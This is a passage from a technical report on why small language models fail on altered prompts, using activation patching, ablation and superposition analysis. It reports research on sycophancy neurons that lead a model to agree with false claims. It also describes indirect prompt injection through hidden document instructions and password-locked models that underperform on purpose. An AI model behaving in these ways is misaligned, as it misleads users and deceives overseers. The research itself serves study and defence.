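1. Collect pairs in which the model answers the clean definition correctly and the misspelt one wrongly, leaving out any pairs that helped to rank the neurons.
2. Choose an output score $y$, such as the score for "cygnet" minus the score for the wrong answer.
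3. Run the model on both prompts and record the neurons' activations at matching tokens.
4. Run the clean prompt again with the activations from the misspelt one copied in, and see whether the answer goes wrong.
5. Run the misspelt prompt again with the clean activations copied in, and see whether the answer recovers.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with comparison neurons.

The shift is sufficient for the failure if copying it into the clean run produces the failure. It is necessary if undoing it in the misspelt run restores the correct answer. Both terms apply only to the model and prompts tested, because everything else in the run stays the same.

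Results usually fall between the extremes, so researchers often report how much of the score they recovered in step 5:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{altered}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{altered}}}.$$

If $y$ is 3 on the clean definition, −1 on the misspelt one and 1 after patching, the recovery is (1 + 1)/(3 + 1), or 50%. Recovery exceeds 100% if patching moves $y$ past its clean value.

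The two directions can give different results. Suppose a typo shifts neurons A and B, and a researcher patches only A. The outcome depends on how the two shifts combine:

| | Either shift alone breaks the answer | Only both shifts together break it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A's shift into the clean run | The answer breaks | The answer stays right |
| Undo A's shift in the misspelt run | The answer stays wrong | The answer recovers |

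Neuron A's shift is sufficient but not necessary in the left-hand column, and necessary but not sufficient in the right-hand column. A researcher who tested only one direction could wrongly dismiss the neuron.

It also matters which wrong answer appears. If the typo made the model answer "duckling" and copying the shift into the clean run also produces "duckling", the neurons probably contribute to the original failure. If copying the shift produces "the the the" instead, the intervention may simply have broken the model.

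Ablation on clean prompts tests whether the model needs the neurons for the task. Models did need Tsuji and colleagues' typo neurons. They also needed Melamed and colleagues' distinguishing dimensions, since removing these in most layers disrupted natural prompts about as much as optimised ones. Neither result shows that the shift itself causes a failure.

### Choosing comparison neurons

Changing 1,200 neurons at once will probably do some damage whichever ones they are. Researchers therefore repeat the intervention on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. These should preferably come from the same layers, since a change in the last layer can have a very different effect from one in the first. Several random sets are better than one because they show how much the effect varies by chance.

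Random neurons are still a weak comparison if the top-ranked ones are unusually active. Most neurons in a random set may already be close to zero, so setting them to zero hardly changes anything. A stricter comparison pairs each top-ranked neuron with another from the same layer that has a similar average activation. For patching, the comparison neuron should make a similar change to the residual stream. That change has size

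$$|a_i(p') - a_i(p)| \, \lVert v_i \rVert,$$

where $\lVert v_i \rVert$ is the length of the neuron's output weights. If the top-ranked neurons still have a much larger effect than these matched ones, the direction in which they push must matter as well as the size of the push.

Another control is to patch the same neurons at an unrelated token, or with activations from an unrelated prompt. This tests whether the effect depends on the token position and the specific activations used.

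### When other components hide a cause

An ablation can understate a neuron's importance if other parts of the model make up for its loss, an effect called self-repair. Researchers earlier found an attention head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. Ablating a component that favours the right answer leaves such a head with less to suppress, so the answer's score falls by less than the component originally added.

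Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair generally works like this. In their view, the components that seem to compensate are not backups that switch on after damage, because they were already pushing the other way. They studied four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether a statement was true. One or two "core" neurons in each model accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers gave these neurons different doses and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each of many later units $r$:

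$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core neurons, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the unit responds to them. A unit with a negative slope opposes the core's signal and is called a counterweight, while a unit with a positive slope passes the signal on. Of the 81 units that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. This proportion may not hold for neurons in general, because the researchers chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity.

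Suppose a core neuron adds 4 points to the right answer, and a counterweight has $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$. The counterweight contributes −1 point when the core is intact (a dose of 1) and 0.5 points when the core's signal is removed (a dose of 0). With the signal removed, the answer loses 4 points from the core but gains 1.5 from the counterweight, so the ablation measures an effect of only 2.5 points.

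Ahmad and colleagues found that the response varied with dose in a roughly straight line, whereas a backup that switches on only after serious damage would give a flat line and then a bend. They fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, and it predicted the response at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of the unit's range. Testing only these two intermediate doses can't rule out every gentle curve, and the response levelled off beyond −1.

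They also tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Ann". Seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could affect followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. So the problem occurs in small models too, though this test covered heads rather than neurons.

Ablation can also miss a cause when the same information is available in two places. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gives an example involving token positions in a much larger model. Mean ablation at one position outside the model's answer had no reliable effect, yet the signal there was enough to restore the model's ability to detect errors. Ablating that position together with a second one did more damage than ablating the second alone. In layer 27, a score for how well the model told right answers from wrong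 ones, where 0 means not at all, was 0.82 after ablating only the second position and 0.31 after ablating both.

If ablating a single neuron leaves the answer unchanged, that is therefore weak evidence that the neuron plays no part. Testing neurons in groups helps when several do the same job. To prevent later components from compensating for the ablation, a researcher can hold them at their clean activations, which isolates the neuron's direct effect on the output.

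### An attention head that favours the wrong letter

In 2024, García-Carrasco and colleagues published one of the first attempts to trace a language model's adversarial failures to particular components. They first found the parts of GPT-2 small that predict the third letter of an acronym, then searched for words that make the model get that letter wrong.

To find those parts, they ran the model with the third word replaced by another from their dataset, then patched the output of one attention head at a time from that run into the original run. They measured how far the right letter's score then fell relative to the highest-scoring wrong letter. Three of the model's 144 heads accounted for most of the effect: 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head. Further experiments suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its first letter.

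The researchers then collected the 1,000 failures described earlier, in which third words beginning with A or S were over-represented. Their algorithm used gradients to move the third word's embedding towards a wrong answer, then chose the nearest noun on their list.

Finally, they looked for the heads responsible, using logit attribution. This method estimates how much a head's output directly adds to a token's score, or logit:

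$$\text{attribution}_k(h) = W_U[k] \cdot h,$$

where $h$ is the head's output and $W_U[k]$ is the vector that the model uses to score token $k$. When the right letter was A, all three heads favoured a wrong letter over the right one, and 10.10 did so by far the most. Its output consistently favoured Q. The failures with S gave the same result, so the researchers concluded that head 10.10 was the main source of the vulnerability.

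The evidence does not establish that conclusion. Patching showed that head 10.10 matters for acronyms in general, but attribution on the failed prompts measures only what the head adds to the final scores, not whether the model would answer correctly if the head behaved normally. To test that, a researcher could take a failed prompt whose third word begins with A, copy in the output of head 10.10 from a successful prompt with a different third word beginning with A, and see whether the model now answers "A".

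Some negative attributions were also inevitable because of how García-Carrasco and colleagues selected the failures. In each one, the right letter scores lower than some wrong letter, so at least one component must favour the wrong one. A head that normally writes the answer is an obvious candidate, even if the mistake began earlier. For example, an early feed-forward layer might have garbled the information about the third word, and head 10.10 might have copied the garbled information. The result is still more specific than a list of units that shift, because it identifies both a component and the letter it favours. But the component is a head, and they did not trace the error to individual neurons.

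### Patching the top neurons in Gemma 2 2B

An exploratory project, which took about 20 hours, tested individual neurons in Gemma 2 2B. It ranked them by shift times gradient and then patched the top ones. One experiment used the prompts "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and "The capital of the state containing San Francisco is", whose correct answers are "Austin" and "Sacramento". These prompts are not adversarial, but the method would work the same way on a typo.

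On the Dallas prompt, Sacramento's score started 6.15 below Austin's. Copying selected activations in layer 19 from the San Francisco prompt reduced the gap to 0.43 and raised the probability of "Sacramento" from 0.07% to 15.4%. Neuron 270 alone accounted for an estimated 70% to 80% of the predicted effect. The change predicted from the gradients was 7.70, about 35% more than the actual 5.71, which fits the earlier warning that gradients are reliable only for small changes.

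When the author patched neurons in several layers at once, the patch had almost no effect in layers 0 to 8 and a partial effect in layers 9 to 17. Patching neurons in layers 18 to 25 could make "Sacramento" the preferred answer, in some cases with only five neurons. These late neurons may only pass on an answer the model has already computed, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that they compute which city is the capital. Similarly, if patching late neurons transferred a wrong answer caused by a typo, that could show where the model carries the error but not where the error began.

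The largest effect came from a different pair of prompts. Both ended in the same question, but the model repeated the question after one and began to answer it after the other. Patching the top 100 neurons changed the difference between the scores of two possible first words by 11.06. Patching random neurons changed it by 0.05, and patching the top 100 at the wrong token changed it by 0.75.

A commenter objected that this is unsurprising, because even if neurons were random, a few would have large effects and sorting by gradient would find them. The author replied that the ranking uses more than the gradient. Many neurons with large gradients barely shift between the prompts, and many that shift a lot have tiny gradients. Neither group transfers the answer. The author was also surprised that the selected neurons were easier to interpret than most.

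The reply explains why shift times gradient finds better candidates than either quantity alone, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The score estimates the effect that the experiment then measures, so the top neurons should show large effects by construction. Suppose the scores of all 239,616 neurons followed a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of $s$. The top 100 scores would average about $3.6s$ and add up to about $360s$, while a random 100 would typically add up to about $10s$, positive or negative. Sorting alone would therefore make the top group's predicted effect about 36 times larger than the random group's, even if no neuron had a meaningful role.

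The reported ratio of 221 comes from dividing the 11.06 change in output by 0.05, the change from a random set of neurons. Random effects tend to cancel, so another random set could easily have given 0.5 and a ratio of 22. The absolute change of 11.06 is better evidence, because it shows that these 100 shifts together are enough to change the output substantially on that pair of prompts. To show that the neurons have a consistent role, the author would need to choose them using some prompt pairs and patch them on others.

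The claim about interpretability has a similar weakness. Within a prompt, the top neurons' highest activations averaged 7.95 standard deviations, compared with 4.13 for all neurons, which suggests that these neurons respond sharply to particular tokens. But the size of a neuron's shift correlated with the sharpness of its peaks (0.39), so selecting neurons partly by their shift would tend to favour sharp peaks anyway.

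### Removing top-ranked units until the model collapses

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) ranked units by how much they respond to noise, then removed them one after another. They added random noise 100 times to the token embeddings of an ordinary 30-token Wikipedia passage. A unit's score was its average absolute change, a measure much like neuron sensitivity in image models.

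They set the top unit to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and stopped when perplexity on the passage had risen at least tenfold. They tested 21 models, six of which appear here with their perplexity on a larger set of Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Units set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 3 | 18.2 | 1.76 million |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 | 17.7 | 1.58 million |
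| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11 | 12.4 | 401 |
| Gemma 2B (first generation) | 9 | 12.6 | 2.36 × 10¹⁶ |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 5 | 11.2 | 3,340 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 | 13.4 | 379,000 |

Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a perplexity of about 128,000. With four units removed, the two Llama models had even higher perplexities, which means they gave high probabilities to wrong tokens.

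Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four units in Llama 3.2 1B. Perplexity was 17.9 with none removed, between 18.1 and 18.5 with any one removed, and between 22.7 and 24.9 with any three removed. With all four removed, it was 1.59 million. Because the units are redundant, someone who ablated them one at a time would have wrongly concluded that none of them mattered much.

Most of these units do not seem to be neurons in the sense used here. The published proportions imply that Qin and colleagues counted about 62 million units in Llama 3.2 1B, but its feed-forward layers contain 131,072 neurons. Most of the critical units belong to the down-projection, the matrix that turns a layer's neuron activations into its contribution to the residual stream. If the researchers recorded that matrix's output, each unit is one coordinate of that contribution and combines the activations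 of many neurons.

The two matrices that feed the neurons are closer to the definition used here. Removing their top units did serious damage, but much less than removing four down-projection units, which caused a collapse. In Llama 3.2 1B, perplexity rose from 17.9 to 73.6 with the top ten removed and to 307 with the top 1,000 removed.

Noise serves only to rank the units. Qin and colleagues measured the damage on ordinary text, so the experiment shows that the models need these units, not that noise does its harm through them. Several other results suggest that the models need them for almost everything:

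- In a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the method found the same three units for 16 inputs that covered different kinds of text and several languages.
- Removing the critical units from three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters reduced their scores to zero on all seven benchmarks, which included mathematics, coding and factual questions.
- The seven units identified in Llama 3.3 70B also caused a collapse when the researchers removed them from Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B.

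If these units were specific to a perturbation, they would change with the perturbation and matter little on clean text, but they do neither. The noise may also have been too strong to resemble any realistic change to a prompt. Its standard deviation was 5, while the entries of a token embedding are often far smaller than 1, so the noise could have masked the text.

The units may rank highly because their activations are large even on ordinary inputs, as massive activations are. Qin and colleagues repeated the test at higher numerical precision, got almost identical results, and concluded that the units were not just unusually large, but this rules out only rounding errors. They have more relevant evidence from models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, where removing up to 1,000 units chosen by activation size did far less damage than removing the few critical ones. This suggests that the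 critical units are not simply those with the largest activations. Replacing the critical units' activations with their averages instead of zeros would show whether the models depend on the information in these units or only on their usual activation level.

The method is also unstable on short inputs. In Llama 3.3 70B, it returned between 10 and 39 units for inputs of fewer than ten tokens, depending on the text, but stabilised at seven for longer ones. A longer list doesn't necessarily contain more critical units. The search removes units in order of rank, so if a short input pushes one essential unit down to 39th place, the search also removes the 38 above it, including any that do nothing. Many prompts in studies of small models are similarly short, such as "A young swan" and the ten-token optimised prompts for Pythia-1.4B. A ranking from one such prompt could include many irrelevant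 units, though Qin and colleagues tested the effect of length in only one, much larger, model.

### Neurons that control whether a model corrects a false claim

Liu and colleagues offer stronger evidence that a small group of feed-forward neurons causes the changed output. They tested the sycophancy neurons they had found in Qwen3.5-2B on 200 new false premises from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. Removing ten neurons cut the share of premises that the model corrected from 51.5% to zero.

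Doubling the neurons' activations instead raised the correction rate to 88%. The two results are more convincing together than alone, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from correcting falsehoods, but few would lead it to correct more of them when reversed. Using new questions also avoids the problem of ranking and testing neurons on the same prompts.

The neurons interact. In a smaller test with 16 prompts, removing one neuron changed the outcome for one prompt and removing another changed it for two, but removing both changed it for five. The exact size of these effects is uncertain. With five neurons removed, the model still corrected 4 of the 16 claims, but it corrected none in five repeats on random halves of the same 16 prompts.

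The model's answers also suggest that these neurons control less than the fall to zero implies. When Liu and colleagues suggested that the capital of France was London, the intact model answered no and named Paris. With ten neurons removed, it began "Yes, that is correct", then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris is the capital of France. The neurons therefore seem to affect whether the model opens by agreeing or disagreeing, while the information it needs to give the right answer is stored elsewhere in the model.

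Whether the neurons help depends on the prompt. Liu and colleagues think the neurons make the model treat what it has just read as possibly wrong. This leads it to correct false claims in a user's question. But when the model has already answered correctly and the user disputes the answer, the same neurons lead it to apologise and sometimes switch to a wrong answer.

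## Why altered prompts move neurons

Patching can show that a neuron's shift helps turn "cygnet" into "duckling", but not why a typo moved that neuron. The model may rely on a cue that worked well in training but that no person would use, and the typo may have changed that cue. The shift would then reflect something the model learned. Alternatively, the layer may represent so many features that small changes in several of them add up to a false reading of another. The shift would then show only that the layer's features interfere with one another. Or the altered text may contain tokens that were rare in training, and the neuron may be responding to unfamiliar input.

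Most of the evidence on learned cues and crowding comes from image classifiers and toy networks, so it is uncertain how well it applies to language models.

### Cues that people would not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks on image classifiers often work by changing patterns that really do predict the right answer. They use "feature" in its older sense, for a property of the input that can be expressed as a number $f(x)$. Suppose the label $y$ is either +1 or −1 and the feature averages zero. A useful, non-robust feature is one for which

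$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0,$$

where $\delta$ ranges over the small changes an attacker may make. Suppose one cue favours the right label by 0.8 on average and a fainter cue favours it by 0.2. If an attacker can shift either by 0.5, the averages fall to 0.3 and −0.3, so the fainter cue now points to the wrong label. Ordinary training still rewards a classifier for using both cues, because both improve its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

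To test whether such cues exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures that seemed to have the wrong labels. They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, chose a new class at random, such as "cat", and changed the pixels imperceptibly until an existing classifier labelled the picture a cat. They then labelled it "cat" and trained a new classifier only on pictures altered and relabelled in this way. The new classifier was 63.3% accurate on unaltered photographs with their correct labels, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The pixel changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

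Some of that accuracy may come from faint traces of robust features in the altered pictures, such as a cat's visible shape, as Goh (2019) pointed out in a reply, *Robust Feature Leakage*. He attributed at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to this leakage. A second version of the experiment is less open to this objection, because Ilyas and colleagues gave all the pictures in a class the same new label. Every dog might be labelled "cat", for example. The visible content then consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy on normal photographs was still 43.7%.

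But some attacks don't use predictive patterns. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%. Then they made attacks that fooled one classifier but not others trained the same way from different random starting weights. Classifiers trained on the attacked pictures scored only 11.3% and 7.8%, so they had learned almost nothing about real photographs. Crawford and colleagues call these attacks adversarial bugs because the attacks rely on quirks of one set of weights.

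Bugs were common among weak attacks. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 3/255 of its range, about 40% of the successful attacks barely changed the average output of four other classifiers. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. The bugs were also fragile. After a random mixture of flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, only 3.9% of the non-transferring attacks still produced the chosen wrong label, compared with 95.1% of ordinary attacks.

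Applying the definition to text requires deciding which small changes to allow. If typos are allowed, the word "swan" could itself count as a non-robust feature, because it is an excellent clue to "cygnet" but one wrong character can destroy it. People use the same clue but can still recognise the word despite the typo. A neuron whose activation drops at "s5wan" might therefore have learned the right feature, but in a form that depends too much on spelling.

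*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) draws a related distinction between two kinds of non-robust image features. Some respond to small patterns tied to meaningful ones. Others respond to dataset artefacts unrelated to anything meaningful, and only this second kind is a clear candidate for a wrongly learned rule.

### Features that interfere with one another

Superposition can produce a shift without any such cue. Suppose a layer has only two dimensions but represents three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

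$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

If the features have strengths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the layer's vector is $h = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + a_3 v_3$. Later layers read the first feature by projecting $h$ onto $v_1$, which gives

$$v_1 \cdot h = a_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}a_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}a_3.$$

If the second and third features each fall by $e$, each change adds $e/2$ to the reading of the first feature. That reading rises by $e$, even though the first feature itself hasn't changed. For example, suppose we measure strengths from their usual levels, all three features start at zero, and a later neuron fires when the reading exceeds 0.25. Lowering the second and third features by 0.3 each raises the reading to 0.3, so the neuron fires.

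The three directions add up to zero, so the layer's vector has moved by $-e v_2 - e v_3 = e v_1$. It would have moved the same way if the first feature had risen by $e$. If the two coordinates were neurons, the first would shift by $e$ and the second would not move in either case, so ranking the activation shifts in this layer could not show which explanation was correct. A researcher would have to look at the input or at earlier layers to see which features had changed.

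In a larger layer, the individual changes can be much smaller. If 200 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, an attacker who shifts them all by 0.05 in the right direction raises the target's reading by 1, even though each feature contributes only 0.005. On ordinary inputs most features are absent and the interference from those present tends to stay small, but an attacker can choose a combination that rarely or never occurs naturally.

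Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to name the class with the most evidence in the input. The networks compressed the evidence into fewer dimensions than there were classes. In such a network, the best attack from class $s$ to class $t$ changes each input $i$ by an amount

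$$\delta_i \propto v_i \cdot (w_t - w_s),$$

where $v_i$ is the direction in which the network represents the input, and $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the directions from which it reads the two classes. An input that has nothing to do with either class still changes if its direction overlaps with their difference.

Gradient-based attacks closely matched this formula. Their cosine similarity with the predicted direction, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores in a linear network, so a gradient attack should follow it with or without superposition.

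The control experiment is more convincing. When Stevinson and colleagues removed the compression by giving the network as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the predicted class without changing which class had the most evidence. The vulnerability therefore depended on compression, at least in this simple network.

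*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability to attack rises with the number of features per dimension, but it is cautious about extending this result to real models. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the relationship in both directions. Their toy networks had to reconstruct 100 features after compressing them into 20 dimensions. When the features were present less often, the networks packed more of them into the same space and generally became easier to attack. When they instead trained networks on attacked inputs, the networks became more robust and packed in fewer features. In one pair of networks, average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

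Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet18, a standard image classifier, using sparse autoencoders. In the last of its four main stages, an ordinary picture activated about 126 autoencoder features. A strong attack raised this to 351, while a weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128. The larger increase would fit an attack that slightly shifts many interfering features at once. But the count could also rise because the autoencoder represents unfamiliar activations poorly and uses more features to approximate them. They had no way to change superposition directly in ResNet18, so they could not test whether it caused the vulnerability there.

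Experiments by Stevinson and colleagues on larger image classifiers suggest that interference matters more when a network compresses its representations more tightly. The team used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes it did not target. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when a classifier had to squeeze the ten CIFAR-10 classes through two dimensions, and 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. In classifiers without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions in effective use from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

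Language models have fewer dimensions at the output than tokens to score. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B computes more than 128,000 token scores from a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

### Where the two explanations overlap

Crawford and colleagues treat transfer between separately trained classifiers as a sign that an attack uses patterns in the data. But in Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks, attacks based on interference could transfer too, depending on which inputs tended to occur together in training. With independent inputs, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs occurred together in pairs, 33% did. When the training data fixed the arrangement of features completely apart from rotation, 98% did.

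An attack that works on several models could therefore rely on a cue they all learned, or on interference they share because they had the same training data. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelled pictures. On this view, the pixel changes contain combinations of useful patterns that interfere with the target class, so a new classifier can still learn something from them. Both explanations may apply to the same attack, because a model can store a useful but brittle cue in neurons that also store other features.

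### Rare tokens and odd combinations

These experiments used images, which have no tokens, so they don't test whether unfamiliar input makes a neuron shift. The rare tokens that Melamed and colleagues found in optimised prompts may push neurons in directions that reflect neither learned cues nor interference between well-formed features.

Removing rare tokens from a prompt doesn't make it familiar if the remaining tokens form an unusual combination. If a tokeniser splits "s5wan" into "s", "5" and "wan", the model has processed each piece many times, but probably almost never in that order.

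If unfamiliarity alone explained the shifts, random strings as improbable as an optimised prompt should shift the same neurons by similar amounts. Chan and colleagues' random edits don't test this because they were more probable than their attacks.

### Are shifts concentrated or spread out?

A list of top-ranked neurons is most useful if those neurons account for much of the change. One way to measure this is to sort the neurons by the size of their shifts, so that $|\Delta_{(1)}| \geq |\Delta_{(2)}| \geq \dots$, and calculate the share of the total squared shift carried by the top $k$ of $n$ neurons:

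$$S_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Delta_{(i)}^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_{(i)}^2}.$$

The three invented neurons from earlier had mean differences of 4, 0.8 and 1.0, so neuron A accounts for 16/17.64, or 91%, of the total squared shift. The standardised differences are 0.5, 4 and 0.47, which makes neuron B account for 97%. The shift looks highly concentrated in one neuron either way, but it is a different neuron each time, so it is safer to standardise first.

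This share also needs a baseline. If every neuron in Gemma 2 2B shifted by the same amount, the top 1,200 would account for 0.5% of the total shift. If the shifts followed a bell curve around zero, the top 1,200 would account for about 5%, simply because they were selected for being the largest. A share of 6% would therefore be unremarkable, while 60% would show that the shift is concentrated in those neurons.

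A single feature can shift many neurons. In the three-feature example, the layer's vector moved along the first coordinate, so only one neuron shifted. If the neurons' axes were rotated by 45 degrees, the same movement would be split equally between the two neurons. A cue stored across hundreds of neurons would shift each of them modestly, and we could not use the share to tell this apart from hundreds of separate changes.

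Effects on the output can also be concentrated in a few neurons or spread across many. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers so that it becomes more likely to give the preferred one. According to an earlier account, DPO makes models less toxic mainly by reducing the activation of a few toxic neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in GPT-2 Medium, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B by measuring how much of the behavioural change a small group of neurons could explain.

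The researchers first trained a probe to find a direction in the residual stream that represents toxic language. In each model, they selected the 256 neurons whose output weights pointed most strongly in that direction. They then set these neurons' activations in the pre-DPO model to their average values after DPO, and measured the toxicity of the model's answers to 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke offensive text.

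| Model | Toxicity before DPO | With 256 toxic neurons patched | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |

The rest of the effect was spread over most of the feed-forward neurons. Shifts in slightly more than half of them reduced the toxic signal and shifts in the others increased it, leaving a small net reduction in each layer. When Yang and colleagues patched all the neurons that reduced the signal, about 124,000 of them in Gemma 2 2B, toxicity in that model fell to 0.260, close to the result of DPO. In GPT-2 Medium and Mistral 7B, patching reduced toxicity more than DPO did. It could do so because it left out the neurons whose shifts increased the signal.

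These results measure between-model shifts, the changes in activation on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a model slightly, and DPO penalises moving too far from the original model, which may encourage many small changes. A typo changes a few tokens but no weights. Its effects may be much more concentrated, like the correction of false premises in Qwen3.5-2B, which Liu and colleagues stopped by removing ten neurons.

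Yang and colleagues also chose neurons by the direction of their output weights rather than the size of their shifts. The 256 neurons with the largest shifts might have explained more of the effect, or less. The result is a good reason to doubt that neurons obviously connected to a behaviour account for most of a change in that behaviour, but it doesn't show how much of the change would be missed by ranking neurons by shift.

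### Changes in the shape of a whole layer

An attack may also change how a model's activations are arranged relative to one another. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes in six models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, all larger than this report's limit for a small model. Most of its data came from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model processes along with the user's request.

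For each prompt, they recorded a layer's residual-stream vector at the last token and treated it as a point in space. They compared clouds of 4,096 points from clean prompts with clouds of 4,096 points from attacked ones, using a method called persistent homology:

1. Link every pair of points that are closer together than some distance.
2. Gradually increase the distance, so that separate groups merge and the links form loops.
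3. Record when groups merge, and when each loop appears and fills in.

Points from attacked prompts were typically further apart, and they formed fewer but longer-lasting loops. Fay and colleagues call this topological compression, because the cloud's large-scale structure is simpler even though its points are more spread out. However, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the number of loops rose in some layers and fell in others, and the smallest model had more loops in its last layer. A pattern similar to topological compression also appeared in two models that the researchers had fine-tuned to underperform unless the prompt contained a password.

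In every model, a simple classifier perfectly distinguished sets of activation vectors from attacked prompts from sets from clean prompts. But each decision used thousands of prompts, so this accuracy is weak evidence that the classifier could recognise a single attack. In Mistral 7B, logistic regression on individual activation vectors was already 87% accurate in the first layer and 100% accurate by the middle of the model. The geometric method has the advantage of describing how attacked and clean activations differ.

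That description doesn't identify the cause. The attacked prompts contained an extra task, often taken from a collection of harmful requests, and they might spread out more simply because these tasks make their text more varied. Fay and colleagues did separate attacks that the model carried out from those it refused or ignored. In the middle layers, they measured how evenly neighbouring points spread in different directions. Compared with clean prompts, the spread was more even for attacks the model carried out or ignored, and less even for those it refused. A more even spread therefore can't simply be a sign that an attack worked.

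The change in shape also doesn't show whether a few neurons are responsible. Fay and colleagues' "neuron-level" analysis uses residual-stream dimensions as its units rather than neurons. A few very large dimensions could dominate the distances between points, or thousands of small changes could add up to the same result. In a small model, a researcher could standardise every dimension, remove those that shift most, and see whether the difference in shape remains.

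### Telling the explanations apart in a small model

Learned cues, interference and unfamiliarity lead to different predictions about what happens to a shift when the researcher changes the prompt or retrains the model:

| Experiment | If the neuron responds to a learned cue | If features interfere | If the text is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at ordinary text that activates the neuron | The same cue appears there and predicts the same output | The neuron's usual feature appears there but not in the altered prompt | Much of the text is also rare or strange |
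| Replace rare tokens with common ones that have the same effect on the output | The shift remains | The shift may remain | The shift shrinks |
| Train a wider model on the same data | The corresponding shift remains | The shift shrinks | The shift remains |
| Train further on natural sentences that contain the rare tokens | The shift remains | The shift mostly remains | The shift shrinks |

Looking at ordinary text is the easiest of these tests. If the model's training data is public, as it is for Pythia, researchers can check whether a cue predicts the output in that data. A sparse autoencoder could help detect interference by showing whether many features changed slightly in an earlier layer before one feature changed a lot in a later layer. But as in ResNet18, the autoencoder's errors could look like extra features, so researchers should first check how well it reconstructs activations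 on altered prompts.

Training a wider model tests interference more directly, but the model may use the extra dimensions to represent more features, leaving just as many features per dimension. Researchers could avoid this by using an artificial language with a known number of features. They could then give the model one dimension per feature, as Stevinson and colleagues did. However, such a language may leave out whatever makes real text difficult.

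Researchers could also train several copies of a small model from different random starting weights and try the same altered prompts on all of them. Language models have been trained repeatedly in this way before, and Crawford and colleagues cite a study of fifty pre-training runs. If a prompt changes the output of only one copy, the cause is probably not a cue that all the copies learned. If it produces the same wrong answer in every copy, both a shared cue and shared interference remain possible. Rare tokens might disrupt every copy but lead to different wrong answers, because each copy started with different random vectors for those tokens and training changed them little.

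Researchers could run a text version of the mislabelled-picture experiment. They would train a new small model on optimised prompts paired with the outputs those prompts produce, then test whether it became better at predicting the same outputs after natural prompts. If it did, the optimised prompts must contain cues that also work in ordinary language. Researchers would first have to remove readable clues, such as "throne" in the prompt for the Tower of London, because the new model could otherwise succeed by learning associations that any person would recognise.

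## Activation shifts as a sign of failure on unfamiliar inputs

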